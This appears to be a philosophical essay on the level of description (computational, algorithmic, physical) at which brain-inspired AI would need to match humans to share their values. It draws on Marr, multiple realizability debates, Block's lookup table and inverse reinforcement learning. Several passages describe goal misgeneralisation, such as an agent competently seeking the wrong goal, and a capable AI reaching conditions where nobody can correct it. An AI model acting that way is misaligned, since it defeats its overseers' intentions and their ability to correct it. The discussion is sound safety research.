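# At Which Level of Description Would Brain-Inspired AI Need to Match Humans to Share Their Values?

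## What does it mean for an AI to match a human at one level of description?

Brain-inspired AI is artificial intelligence that deliberately copies some feature of the brain, such as its learning signals, its way of encoding images or its wiring. Most of this work aims to make machines more capable, but a smaller group of researchers hopes it could also make them safe. People often care about one another, and something in the human brain must account for this. In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap of such ideas, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) describe studying this "natural alignment" as a promising route to safe AI. If engineers could reproduce its cause in a machine, the machine might come to have human values. "Values" here means the things an agent cares about for their own sake, as shown by what it pursues in new and familiar situations.

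The hope that brain-inspired AI would share human values leaves open what engineers would have to copy. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch both tell the time, but they use different mechanisms. Whether an AI is "like" a human brain similarly depends on the level of description, meaning how abstractly we describe the two. Brain scientists usually take their levels from David Marr, who studied vision at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1970s.

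### Marr's cash register

Marr explained the levels in his book *Vision* (1982) with a supermarket cash register. The computational level, the most abstract, concerns what the device does and why. The register does addition, which takes pairs of numbers to single numbers, however they are written. The reason lies in shoppers' firm intuitions about how a shop should combine prices. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order in which goods reach the cashier should not change the bill, and neither should sorting them into two piles and paying for each. Returning an item for a refund should bring the cost back to zero. Marr pointed out that these conditions together define addition, so addition is the right thing for a cash register to compute.

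The algorithmic level concerns how a device carries out its task. This requires a representation, the internal pattern that encodes a thing or situation, and a procedure that works on it. A cash register typically uses decimal digits, adds the rightmost ones first and carries when a sum exceeds nine. Binary digits would work just as well, with different steps. The choice matters because every representation makes some information explicit and other information harder to recover. Decimal notation makes powers of ten easy to spot and powers of two harder, while binary does the reverse.

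The implementation level concerns the physical parts. A child who adds on paper from right to left may follow the same algorithm as the transistors in a cash register, even though the physical parts differ. Marr's more unusual example was an unbeatable tic-tac-toe computer that two engineers built out of Tinkertoys, a children's construction set.

Marr thought the levels were only loosely coupled. Hardware favours some algorithms. A brain has about ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, whereas a conventional computer has roughly as many connections as switching elements, so parallel algorithms suit the brain better. But a wide choice remains at each level, so some phenomena are explained at only one or two of them. The afterimage you see after staring at a light bulb comes mainly from the eye's physical mechanisms. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to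 flip between two orientations. Some network in the brain must cause the flipping, but few people would accept an explanation that left out the two solid shapes the drawing could depict.

Caring about other people could resemble either case. If it is like the afterimage, an AI would need physical parts similar to the brain's to have it. If it is like the cube, the AI would need to solve the right problem, and perhaps use the right procedure, but could run on any suitable hardware.

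### A returned wallet

Adding up prices involves no motives, so we need a human example. On an empty station platform, a woman finds a wallet containing an identity card and a lot of cash. She looks up the owner, crosses town and returns the wallet with the cash still in it.

A computational description of this act gives the problem she is solving and why it is the right one for her. One candidate is that she is trying to return the wallet to its owner because losing it hurts him and she does not want him hurt. This implies conditions like those on the shopping bill. She should act the same way whether or not anyone is watching, and she should consider it a failure if the wallet leaves her hands but never reaches him. A woman who only wanted to look honest would meet neither condition. The parallel with the cash register is imperfect, though, because Marr could appeal to a theorem that his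 conditions pick out addition, and there is no such theorem for human motives.

An algorithmic description explains how she gets from seeing the wallet to handing it over. She might picture the owner patting his empty pockets, feel a pang, and choose the action that relieves it. Or she might apply a childhood rule that found things go back, without picturing him. As with numerals, the representation she uses affects which information is explicit. If she encodes the wallet as somebody's loss, the owner's trouble is explicit from the start, whereas if she encodes it as a sum of money, she has to infer that trouble and may not bother.

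The implementation level consists of neurons, synapses and hormones. Philosophers discuss whether transistors could carry the same concern that neurons do. The thesis that one kind of mental state can occur in physically different systems is called multiple realizability.

A household robot could match the woman at some of these levels and not at others. It might share her aim of returning the wallet to its owner, but pursue it by searching through thousands of plans, which is nothing like what happens in her head. A perfect physical copy of her brain would have her procedure and aims, at least at first, but it would also have her prejudices and temper.

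### Why behaviour is less than a goal

Matching a human's behaviour requires less than matching the human at the computational level, though researchers often treat the two as the same. An AI matches a human's behaviour if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, whatever happens inside. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on how to assess consciousness in AI, equates its "behavioural level" with Marr's computational level, which it describes as "the input-output mapping, the goal of the system". *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) labels the top level "computation/behavior".

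Marr's account partly supports equating the computational level with behaviour, since he described a device's performance at this level as a mapping from one kind of information to another. But he also required a demonstration that the mapping suits the task. A table of a till's inputs and outputs, however long, doesn't explain why addition is the right operation for a shop. When they discuss deception in AI, He and colleagues also ask about more than behaviour. Their computational questions include what function the deception serves and what would count as success.

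The slip does little harm with a cash register, because addition is defined for every pair of numbers. It matters more with people, because an observer sees only a limited number of their acts. Someone who returns a hundred wallets could be concerned for the owners, want a good name, or believe that stations have hidden cameras. These are different computations, each with its own "why", but they all lead to the same act in every case so far.

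Knowing a person's goal also lets us identify her mistakes. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) describes the computational level in terms of the abstract problem a system solves and the ideal solution to it. Suppose the woman misreads the address and leaves the wallet with a stranger. Given her goal, this is an error, and she will try to correct it when she finds out. A purely behavioural description would include only the fact that she delivers wallets to that house, and an AI that imitated her behaviour perfectly would copy the error.

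### Levels depend on where one draws the system

Marr's levels are relative to the system under study. Hamrick and Mohamed (2020), in *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning*, show this with DQN, a 2015 program that learned to play Atari video games. At the computational level, its problem is to choose the actions that bring the most reward, given what is on the screen. Its algorithm is Q-learning, which estimates how much reward will follow from each action in each situation and corrects the estimates step by step. The neural network that holds those estimates, including the part that processes the screen image, belongs to the implementation level.

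Hamrick and Mohamed then treat the screen-reading part as its own system. Its problem is to turn an image into a compact description that does not change when objects shift position. Its algorithm is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the image, and its implementation is the graphics processors that run the network. So the same network is part of the implementation when they describe the whole player, but it is the algorithm when they describe only the player's vision. The number of levels is also a choice. Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, used four, with a separate level for mechanisms between the algorithm and the hardware.

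This makes a phrase like "the same goal as a human" ambiguous. If we treat the woman as the system, the goal is to get the wallet to its owner. But we could also treat the system as the learning process in her brain that, over thirty years, made her someone who returns wallets. That process has a different problem to solve. On a common view, it adjusts her behaviour to obtain more of what her brain's reward function scores as good. A reward function is the rule that scores events as good or bad and so drives learning. Her concern for the owner is then part of the solution the process found, as is her policy, the rule that says what she does in each situation. Both descriptions are computational, and an AI could match one without matching the other. A machine with her reward function and a very different life might learn to want other things, while a machine trained directly to return lost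 property could have her goal in this one matter without anything like her reward function.

### Three meanings of "sharing values"

Saying that an AI shares human values can mean that it acts as people do in familiar cases, that it has the same goals as people, or that it keeps those goals in unfamiliar cases.

A robot that returns every wallet it finds on a station platform matches the woman's behaviour, but it may do so only because it has practised with wallets on platforms. A robot that wants the same outcome as she does aims to get the property back to its owner, and will look for another route if he has moved house. Further learning after the robot leaves the factory may weaken that aim. Its idea of an owner as "the person whose face is on the card" may also fail when it has to deal with a forged card, or with a bank account that has no card. A robot with lasting values would still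 aim to return property to its owner after such changes.

Lasting values matter most for safety because developers cannot test every condition an AI will meet. They can test familiar cases and correct what goes wrong, but a very capable AI will itself create some new conditions, including ones in which nobody can correct it any longer.

Experiments with much simpler systems show that an AI can behave well in training without having learned the intended goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts one in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and travelled competently to the old spot. In a powerful system, competent pursuit of the wrong goal would be more dangerous than incompetence. This is usually called goal misgeneralisation. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026)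 defines it as occurring when an agent does well on the training objective during training and remains capable in new conditions, but pursues the wrong goal there. The paper also proves that training may have this result whenever the training environment is ambiguous between goals. Wallets on platforms are such an environment, since concern for owners and concern for reputation lead to the same act.

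Nobody can yet predict which goal a trained agent will pursue in new conditions. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents to pursue one object, or two objects one after the other, and then offers them a choice of two in an unfamiliar environment. It describes the field as still lacking a predictive understanding of how such preferences arise.

Marr wrote that different algorithms for the same computation tend to fail in radically different ways when pushed to their limits or deprived of critical information. He and Tomaso Poggio had devised two algorithms, based on the same computational theory, for judging depth from the slightly different images in the two eyes. Experiments on human perception favoured the second over the first. If motives behave similarly, two agents with the same goal but different procedures could agree for years and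 then act differently under strain, and an AI might need to match people at the algorithmic level too for its values to last as theirs do. This is an analogy from vision, and it needs evidence from motivation before we can rely on it much.

### Copying the machinery or copying the result

Engineers could try to give an AI the values that people end up with, or the machinery that produces those values in people. Steven Byrnes, a brain-like AI safety researcher, describes this choice in *Intro to brain-like AGI safety 12. Two paths forward*, part of a series first published in 2022. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can figure things out and get things done as broadly as people can. In what Byrnes calls "controlled AGI", designers decide what the system should try to do and shape it accordingly. In "social-instinct AGI", they work out the innate drives behind human social and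 moral feeling and install those. Innate drives are the parts of the brain's reward function that genes set, such as pain being bad. Byrnes summarizes the second path roughly as appropriate social instincts plus appropriate life experience producing an AGI with prosocial values.

The idea is older than his series. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already listed "associative value accretion" in *Superintelligence* as a way to load values into a machine. *Superintelligence 20*, a summary of that part of the book, describes it as giving the AI some initial machinery for acquiring new values as it interacts with its surroundings, as humans appear to do.

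Copying the machinery that produces human values spares designers from having to write down what those values are, which moral philosophers have not yet managed to do. But it gives designers less control over the result. Byrnes argues that if an AI resembled people in every respect, its designers could predict its conduct by watching people. It will not resemble them that closely, because it is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community, and the reverse-engineering of the drives will probably be incomplete. The designers would therefore need a detailed theory of how drives and experience combine to make moral intuitions, which he describes as a textbook that nobody has written. Experience also cannot make up for missing drives. As evidence, he points to people who raise wolves or chimpanzees lovingly from birth and get badly hurt.

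The choice between copying the machinery and copying the result is separate from the choice among Marr's levels. An engineer could copy the machinery as an abstract reward function, a learning procedure or a simulated piece of brain.

### How safety proposals divide by level

Mineault and colleagues review seven proposals for using neuroscience to make AI safer and observe that they make "very different bets" on which level matters. They place six of the proposals as follows.

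| Level | Proposal | What the AI would take from the brain |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | Infer the brain's loss and reward functions | The measures of error and success that drive its learning |
| Computational | Build better cognitive architectures | An overall plan of human reasoning, from models in psychology |
| Algorithmic | Train AI systems on brain data | Human intermediate steps and representations |
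| Algorithmic | Build digital twins of sensory systems | The way the senses encode the world |
| Algorithmic and implementation | Build embodied digital twins | Brain activity and behaviour, in a simulated body |
| Implementation | Simulate the brain in biophysical detail | Neurons and their connections |

The seventh proposal is to use neuroscience methods to look inside AI systems. It copies nothing from the brain and is not assigned a level of description.

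Only some of these proposals concern values. The roadmap lists the safety problem each one addresses. Digital twins of the senses, for example, are meant to make AI perception harder to fool. The stated purpose of inferring the brain's reward functions is to get an AI to pursue what people intend, which is also one of the two purposes of training on brain data. The simulations would serve that purpose indirectly, by reproducing a whole mind.

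Mineault and colleagues doubt that any single level will suffice. A detailed physical simulation of the brain is probably many years off and would waste a great deal of computing power. *NeuroAI for AI safety*, the group's own summary of the roadmap, reports that the capacity of electrode recordings doubles every 5.2 years and that of imaging every 1.6 years, while the computing power used for AI doubles every six to ten months. Copying the brain only at the computational or algorithmic level might leave out a property crucial for safety, because it is very hard to forecast which properties matter. The group therefore recommends work at every level, since each adds constraints.

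The argument about missing details is a fair argument from ignorance, but it gives no positive reason to think that physical details matter to values. It is also in tension with another part of the roadmap. Because people wage war and favour their own kind, Mineault and colleagues want to copy the brain's capacity for cooperation without its vices, and they note that such selection is easiest at the computational and algorithmic levels. The more physical detail engineers copy wholesale, the less they can choose what to leave out. Mineault and colleagues also hold that no single level gives a complete picture, but they are discussing how to understand a system. Building one can require less, as aircraft designers needed to understand aerodynamics but not feathers.

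The roadmap's revised version of April 2025 keeps the sorting by level. Mineault's later essay in The Transmitter, *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, eases the tension somewhat. It recommends an "all-of-the-above approach" to neuroscience research, which would cover every level, but for AI it advises copying only the behaviours and computations that help with safety: "We don't have to import brains wholesale". *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), which came out of a US National Science Foundation workshop in August 2025, organises the field by what current AI does badly, such as dealing with the physical world and learning efficiently. It treats safety briefly and does not address the question of levels.

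Byrnes has moved toward a narrower approach. *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, which announces a revision of his series, traces all human desires, including compassion and the desire for justice, directly or indirectly to the brain's innate reward function. He now treats the design of reward functions as a research priority. In the roadmap's terms, he is betting on a match at the computational level, where the system is the learning process and the woman's concern for the wallet's owner is something that process has to produce.

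## Can the same motive exist in different physical systems?

Every proposal in the roadmap for copying the brain assumes that a motive can exist without living neurons. Even the detailed brain simulation would run on computer chips. Philosophers have debated this assumption, called multiple realizability, since the 1960s, and for decades nearly all philosophers of mind accepted it. They mostly discussed pain and hunger, but the arguments also apply to compassion, which matters more for safe AI.

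### Putnam and the octopus

In the middle of the twentieth century some philosophers held that each kind of mental state simply is a kind of brain state, much as water is H2O. This is the identity theory. Hilary Putnam, in *The Nature of Mental States*, a paper of 1967, treated it as a factual hypothesis and argued that a rival was more likely to be true. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If a mental state such as hunger is a kind of brain state, then all hungry creatures share a physical and chemical state that no creature incapable of hunger could be in.
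2. Mammals and octopuses both get hungry.
3. Their brains very probably have no such state in common.
4. So hunger is very probably not a kind of brain state.

Putnam admitted that the third premise might fail in particular cases. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved from different kinds of cells and ended up with almost the same structure, so evolution might also have arrived at the same physical basis for pain in both. But the identity theory requires this for every mental state, so one exception would refute it. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable that an exception exists, and suggested hunger as the likely one.

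Putnam's rival hypothesis was functionalism, the view that a mental state belongs to a given kind because of its causal role, which consists of its causes, its effects on behaviour and its interactions with other mental states. He modelled an organism as a machine with a table of probabilities. For each internal state and set of sensory signals, the table gives the probability of every possible next state and movement. It doesn't specify what the states are physically made of, so anything that occupies the right place in the pattern of transitions counts as the state.

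Putnam thought the pattern for pain had to include an ability to learn from experience, sensors that normally signal damage to the body, and something like a preference function, which ranks outcomes as better or worse for the organism. On his account, an organism is in pain when it receives a kind of signal that those sensors transmit and that its preference function ranks very low. This makes pain partly a matter of motivation.

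Pain is also more than a tendency to behave in a certain way. An organism will put up with pain to get something it values more, and a person under a strong compulsion may hide every sign of it. Putnam also imagined two animals with all their motor nerves cut, one of which has also had its pain fibres cut. Neither can move, so they behave identically, but only the one with intact pain fibres is in pain.

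We can define compassion in the same way, as a state that arises when an agent learns that somebody is suffering, makes the agent prefer that the suffering end, and leads it to help unless helping conflicts with something it values more. The woman who returned the wallet fits this description, and the description doesn't rule out a robot.

Putnam wrote that we expect thirst to work in roughly the same way across species partly because of how we identify it, a remark that later critics could have used against him. We would not call an animal thirsty unless it sought something to drink and stopped after drinking. So some of the similarity between a thirsty octopus and a thirsty human comes from our rule for applying the word.

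### Fodor on money and minds

Jerry Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument from single mental states to whole sciences. The special sciences are those other than basic physics, such as economics and psychology. Many philosophers expected all of them to reduce to physics in the end. To reduce a law of psychology, "S₁ situations bring about S₂ situations", a scientist would need three more laws:

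S₁x ⇌ P₁x

S₂x ⇌ P₂x

P₁x → P₂x

The first two are bridge laws, each pairing a psychological kind with a physical kind. The last is an ordinary law of physics.

Fodor thought such bridge laws would rarely exist, and he used money to show why. Gresham's law states that bad money drives out good. People pay with strings of wampum, with dollar bills and by signing cheques. Each payment is a physical event, but a physical description that covered all of them would be a long list joined by "or", and no law of physics would mention it. The list would also have to cover every form of money that people could possibly invent. He expected psychology to be in the same position, with each of its kinds matched only to a list:

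Sx ⇌ P₁x ∨ P₂x ∨ … ∨ Pₙx

Every instance of compassion would then be a physical event, but the instances would not all belong to one physical kind. Fodor thought machines would strengthen his case, because it seemed increasingly likely that automata could fit psychological descriptions without fitting any neurological ones. This was a prediction in 1974, and he gave no example of a machine that was hungry or in pain.

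Fodor's account also explains why psychological laws have exceptions. "People who feel compassion try to help" is usually true, but it fails when no law connects the physical state underlying someone's compassion on that occasion to any of the physical states that underlie helping. He thought such exceptions were a matter for physiology and of no interest to psychological theory.

Physical differences matter a great deal for safety. If compassion in a machine has a different physical basis from compassion in a person, its lapses will have different causes. A kind person may walk past a lost wallet because she is exhausted. A robot won't get tired in that way, but it could fail because of a memory fault or an odd pattern of pixels. People have very little experience with such machine failures compared with their long experience of human lapses.

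### Kim and the two kinds of jade

Jaegwon Kim (1992) argued in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* that philosophers had misjudged what follows if mental states have many physical bases, a premise he did not dispute. His example was jade, a name that covers two minerals with different structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose we conclude that jade is green after seeing millions of green pieces, then check the records and find that every piece was jadeite. We would have excellent evidence that jadeite is green, but none that nephrite is.

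Kim thought that pain might be like jade, which is two different minerals under one name. Suppose that a different physical state plays the role of pain in humans, in reptiles and in Martians. Pain is then equivalent to a list of three unlike states, which leaves Fodor with a dilemma. If the list is too mixed to appear in scientific laws, then pain should be too, and there can be no general science of pain. If pain can appear in laws, Fodor has to explain why the equivalent list cannot, because his argument against reduction depended on that claim.

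Kim found the first option more convincing. On his view, a particular instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of its physical basis on that occasion, since any further powers would have to appear by magic. If psychologists confirmed that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious, this would be true because of how human brains are wired, so it would give us no reason to expect the same of Martians. There could be a psychology of humans and a psychology of Martians, but a general psychology would only be the two placed side by side. Ruth Millikan, in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, also concludes that if mental kinds are functional kinds with many physical bases, then human, ape, Martian and robot psychology must be different sciences.

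One could object that any kind can be split up this way. Emeralds, for instance, are either African or non-African. Kim answers that all emeralds are similar in the relevant way, so evidence from African ones carries over to the rest. Likewise, evidence about compassion in people carries over to a machine if the difference in mechanism doesn't affect the conduct we care about. If it does, the two are like jadeite and nephrite, and we can learn about the machine's compassion only by studying the machine.

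Other philosophers have resisted Kim's conclusion. Ron McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, denies that having many physical bases disqualifies a psychological kind from science. Barry Loewer (2009) took the title of *Why is there anything except physics?* from a question in Fodor's later defence. Kim's standard seems to threaten more than psychology, since economists generalise about payments even though coins and cheques have very little in common physically.

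A functionalist can also narrow Kim's objection by using his concession that all pains share the pattern of causes and effects that defines pain. Anything that follows from this pattern must be true of every creature in pain, whatever its body is like. The jade problem therefore affects only generalisations that go beyond the definition.

Unfortunately, those are the ones we rely on when we trust compassionate people. By definition, a compassionate machine would be moved to relieve suffering. But we also expect other things of a compassionate person, for example that they will be reluctant to deceive us and will have much the same character next month. All the evidence for these expectations comes from human beings, which is like having tested only jadeite in Kim's example. We could add the expectations to the definition of compassion, but then we would have to check each one before calling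 a machine compassionate.

### The problem of grain

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, dispute the claim that humans and octopuses share a mental state without sharing a brain state. They argue that it looks plausible only because philosophers describe minds coarsely and brains finely. Calling both animals "hungry" ignores differences in what they eat, how they look for it and under what conditions, while Putnam's "physical-chemical state" reflects every small difference between their brains. If we describe both hunger and the brain at the same level of detail, most of the mismatch disappears. Descriptions of hunger then correspond to descriptions of brain activity, whether both are coarse or both are fine.

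Bechtel and Mundale support this by pointing to how neuroscientists work. Korbinian Brodmann's map of the brain's surface, published in 1909 and still in use, drew on 55 species from 11 orders of mammals. He gave the same number to areas that he thought corresponded across species. Researchers study vision in macaque monkeys and expect the results to apply to people. Brain-imaging studies average the activity of many volunteers, and any pattern that remains after averaging must be fairly similar from one brain to the next.

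The Brains Blog's *What is "the grain problem"?* replies that the idea of grain is clear for psychological properties, which we can narrow from vision to colour vision to trichromatic vision, but obscure for brains. The complaint is reasonable, though Brodmann's areas seem a good example of a coarse description of the brain.

The evidence from brain maps comes mainly from mammals, which inherited their brains from common ancestors, and Bechtel and Mundale limit their conclusion to organic life. A computer has no Brodmann areas, so even if they are right about animals, this evidence doesn't count against the possibility that a computer could have the same motive as an animal.

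Bechtel and Mundale's point about grain applies to machines. If someone claims that a nurse and a care robot share a motive because both comfort patients, they are describing the motive very coarsely. Bechtel and Mundale add that the right grain depends on the purpose of the comparison. In AI safety, that purpose is usually to predict what a system will do in untested conditions, so the description of its motive has to be fine enough to include whatever affects its behavior in those conditions.

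### When a difference in parts counts

No two brains are exactly alike, so philosophers need a way to tell a different realization from ordinary variation. Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, in *Multiple Realizability and Evidence*, propose a test. Two things are different realizations of the same kind if they meet these conditions:

- One scientific classification puts them in the same kind.
- Another classification puts them in different kinds.
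- The features that separate them in the second classification are among those that make them members of the same kind in the first.
- The difference between them is distinct from the ordinary variation within the kind.

Polger and Shapiro illustrate the test with watches in *On Multiple Realization* (Blog of the APA, 2017). Digital and analogue watches pass because both are watches, a jeweller would repair them differently, and the mechanisms that distinguish them are the ones that keep time. Two analogue watches with minute hands of slightly different lengths fail because that is mere variation. A digital watch and an hourglass also fail because an hourglass is not enough like a watch to count as one.

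Several well-known examples of multiple realization, in which the same ability seems to have different physical bases, do badly on this test. Janet Levin's (2016) review of Polger and Shapiro's *The Multiple Realization Book* describes their discussion of one such example. Researchers redirected signals from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and the ferrets could still see. But they were worse than normal ferrets at telling things apart, and their sight was good only to the degree that cells in the hearing area had rearranged themselves to resemble the visual area, so where the function was the same, the structure was similar too.

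The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa objected, in comments on Polger and Shapiro's post, that the ferrets are a poor example because they didn't evolve to cope with surgery. He thinks different parts are more likely to perform the same function in the reflex that steadies our gaze, since that reflex had to evolve to keep working as our heads grow. Polger and Shapiro answered that multiple realization was supposed to prevent psychology from reducing to neuroscience, and that nobody had thought variation of this sort would do so. They think some psychological kinds do have several realizations, while others are identical to neural kinds.

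An engineer would classify the woman's mechanism differently from that of a robot that returns wallets, and the gap between them is clearly larger than the gap between two kind people. The difficult condition is that the woman and the robot must share a psychological kind. If the robot returns wallets only because doing so has earned it approval, it resembles the hourglass, which also does something useful but is not a watch. If concern for the owner drives both of them, and the robot's unusual parts produce that concern, then the pair meets the conditions.

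A machine that failed the test for a different reason could still have the motive. Polger and Shapiro point out that a machine with a mind like ours might have parts relevantly like ours. It would then be the same realization in a different material, just as steel and aluminium corkscrews can be. Levin replies that if silicon circuits can count as relevantly like neurons, the standard for similarity is so loose that this may be multiple realization after all. Both views allow compassion in silicon, so engineers don't need to settle the dispute. Either way, someone first has to show that the machine is psychologically like us.

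Polger and Shapiro also deny that imagination can show that different physical systems can have the same mental state. The philosopher Richard Fumerton had written that enough episodes of *Star Trek* would convince anyone that very different brains could support the same mental states. *Evidence and Modality* repeats a line from Polger and Shapiro's book about Commander Data, an android in that series: "stories about Commander Data are not data". They argue that if we have no evidence of an actual case, it should be harder to establish that one is possible.

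### How finely to describe compassion

Whether compassion can exist in different physical systems depends on what we include in it. The coarsest description, "helps others", fits both a lifeguard and an automatic defibrillator. So very different systems can meet it, but it doesn't pick out a motive, because the defibrillator doesn't care about anything.

In a more demanding description, in Putnam's style, the agent wants other people's suffering to end for its own sake and weighs this against its other goals. To fit this description, a machine would need preferences, some representation of another's suffering, and a connection between the two that affects what it does. None of these obviously requires neurons, so the argument for multiple realizability is most useful here.

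We could describe in more detail how compassion works in a particular person. In the woman with the wallet, it might work through a pang at the thought of the owner's trouble. She also learned her concern over many years from people who looked after her and were sometimes angry with her. A machine would match this description only if it had intermediate steps similar to that pang and learned in a similar way. Computer chips might be able to support all of this, but most ways of programming them would not produce it.

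In the most detailed description, compassion is something an agent feels and learns as humans do, with a human body and childhood. This description includes so much human biology that perhaps only a human, or a very close copy of one, could satisfy it. In general, adding requirements to a role may reduce the number of things that can fill it.

The feeling of compassion raises a separate difficulty. Kim notes that some people think the one thing pains have in common is that they hurt, and would reject any physical or functional account of pain. Someone could take the same view of compassion. We might then agree that a machine is moved by suffering but disagree about whether it feels anything. *From cacophony to hierarchy* gives illustrative probabilities, from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, that current language models have the capacity for consciousness. These depend as much on which level of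 description is considered critical as on how the evidence is read. The feeling matters for safety if it helps to produce or maintain the motive. It may well do so in humans, but the philosophical argument does not settle whether it does.

### What follows for a machine

If the argument for multiple realizability is sound, compassion may not require neurons, and we could not rule out a compassionate machine merely because it runs on silicon. This result is useful for brain-inspired AI, but limited.

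A machine that solves the right problem may still need the right algorithm to have the same motive. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that functionalism can be a claim about either Marr's computational level or his algorithmic level. A functionalist can therefore consistently hold that a mental state depends on the procedure a system uses. Putnam's machine table, for example, included internal states as well as movements.

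In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, Ryota Kanai and Shuqin Ma (2026) revise their earlier theory, which defined a system's states by how it would respond to every possible series of inputs. That definition made a mind equivalent to an enormous lookup table with the same responses, so they now also require the internal mechanisms to match, including how those mechanisms would react if somebody interfered with them. Their subject is consciousness, and they do not claim that present digital systems meet the requirement. But a motive that has to persist under new conditions could also depend on internal mechanisms.

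The argument also doesn't show that any particular machine has the motive. Hulls can be made of wood, steel or concrete, but a given block of concrete may not float. Evidence that a robot is compassionate has to come from the robot itself, and good behaviour in familiar cases is weak evidence, as with the wallets on station platforms.

Kim also argues that an engineer who wants a device to have a certain psychology must find, for each mental state, a physical condition that is present in the device exactly when the mental state is. This condition may cover several alternative mechanisms. A physical state that is merely enough to produce the mental state won't do, because the mental state might also occur without it, and the engineer could not control both when it occurs and when it does not. The makers of a compassionate machine would therefore need to know what compassion consists of inside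 the machine, as well as how to train the machine to help. Otherwise, they might not notice if later training removed its concern for owners and left only the habit of returning their wallets.

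## Would matching human behaviour or human goals be enough?

If a robot acted as a kind person would in every situation, its inner workings might not matter, and engineers might not need to work out what compassion consists of inside a machine. The philosopher Ned Block described the most extreme machine of this sort in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, though he was writing about intelligence, not kindness.

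### A machine that looks up its answers

Block was attacking the idea that a system is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything a person types. To build his machine, programmers would list every conversation that people could type in an hour. The list would be enormous but finite, because people can type only so much in that time. The programmers would then keep only the conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence from it. After the judge answers, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

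The machine could pass for Aunt Bertha for an hour, but in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every clever remark it makes. He argued that a robot's senses also need to deliver only a finite number of different inputs in a finite time, so a larger table could control a whole robot. By the same reasoning, a robot could return wallets as reliably as the woman on the platform without caring about their owners.

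Block accepted that a mind could work differently from a human one. He imagined Martians who behave as we do but think by different processes, and thought it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. He claimed only that at least one way of producing the right behaviour, looking it up, involves no intelligence.

Nobody could build the full table. Block considered a rough estimate of 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences, with about 100 sentences in an hour's conversation. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied to this objection that a machine only has to be logically possible to refute a definition. For safety, the table's size matters because it shows how much a perfect behavioural match requires. The programmers foresaw every input the machine could receive during its hour, but it has no answers after that.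 A real machine learns from a tiny sample of possible inputs, and how it responds to the rest depends on the procedure it uses to generalise from that sample.

Some philosophers think that Block's machine would have a mind. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Michael Pelczar imagines replacing a person's brain with a computer that runs a huge workbook of spreadsheets. For each possible state of the senses, the open sheet lists a movement and the number of the sheet to open next. Pelczar argues that the resulting being has the person's beliefs and desires. He holds that beliefs and desires are whatever is mainly responsible for how we are disposed to act, and that this is the way a brain's outputs depend on its inputs.

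David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson objected that a lookup table is static because its makers wrote everything down in advance, so its earlier states do not shape its later ones the way a person's earlier thoughts shape later ones. Pelczar answers that which sheet is open now depends on everything that has happened so far. He adds that he would still have a mind if a demon had written down all his possible responses before he was born.

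Engineers do not have to settle this dispute, because Pelczar's claim is about everything a system is disposed to do, including what it would do in circumstances that never arise. He points out that an atheist who plays a believer on stage behaves like a believer there but would deny God's existence elsewhere. Even if sharing all human dispositions guaranteed human values, matching humans in every test so far would not show that a system shared them all.

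### Three explanations of a returned wallet

Even if researchers knew what a person would do in every possible situation, they could not work out what she wanted from that alone. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, a paper on inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, programmers supply a reward function and the machine finds a policy that earns a lot of reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy and tries to recover the reward function behind it.

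People do not always do what would best serve their goals, so Armstrong and Mindermann divide a person into two parts. The reward function R gives a score between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation. The planner p turns the reward function into a policy, and includes all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward function together explain a policy π if

p(R) = π

Their first theorem is that, for any policy π and any reward function, some planner makes this equation true. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives.

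The example of the woman with the wallet shows how little we learn from this. If she can only return the wallet or keep it, each row below gives an explanation that fits her choice.

| Planner | Score for returning | Score for keeping | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest score | +1 | −1 | Returns it |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest score | −1 | +1 | Returns it |
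| Indifferent: returns it whatever the scores | 0 | 0 | Returns it |

In the top row, she wants the owner to have his wallet and acts accordingly. In the middle row, she wants to keep it but reliably does the opposite of what she wants. In the bottom row, nothing matters to her, and she returns wallets mechanically. The middle row's explanation works for any policy. Armstrong and Mindermann define an anti-rational planner −p as one that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Given −R, −p therefore does what p does given R, because the two minus signs cancel.

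This problem is more serious than the ambiguity between concern for owners and concern for reputation. An observer could eventually tell those motives apart, because they lead to different acts when nobody seems to be watching. But the explanations in the table predict the same behaviour in every situation, so further observation would not help.

A machine that copied the woman's policy would return wallets whichever of the three explanations was correct. But engineers usually want a reward function because they hope the machine will plan better than a person, or act well in places where no person has been. They would give the inferred reward function to a competent planner. With R, the machine would return wallets more efficiently than she does. With −R, it would keep every wallet it found. If the function scored everything zero, the machine would have no reason to prefer any action.

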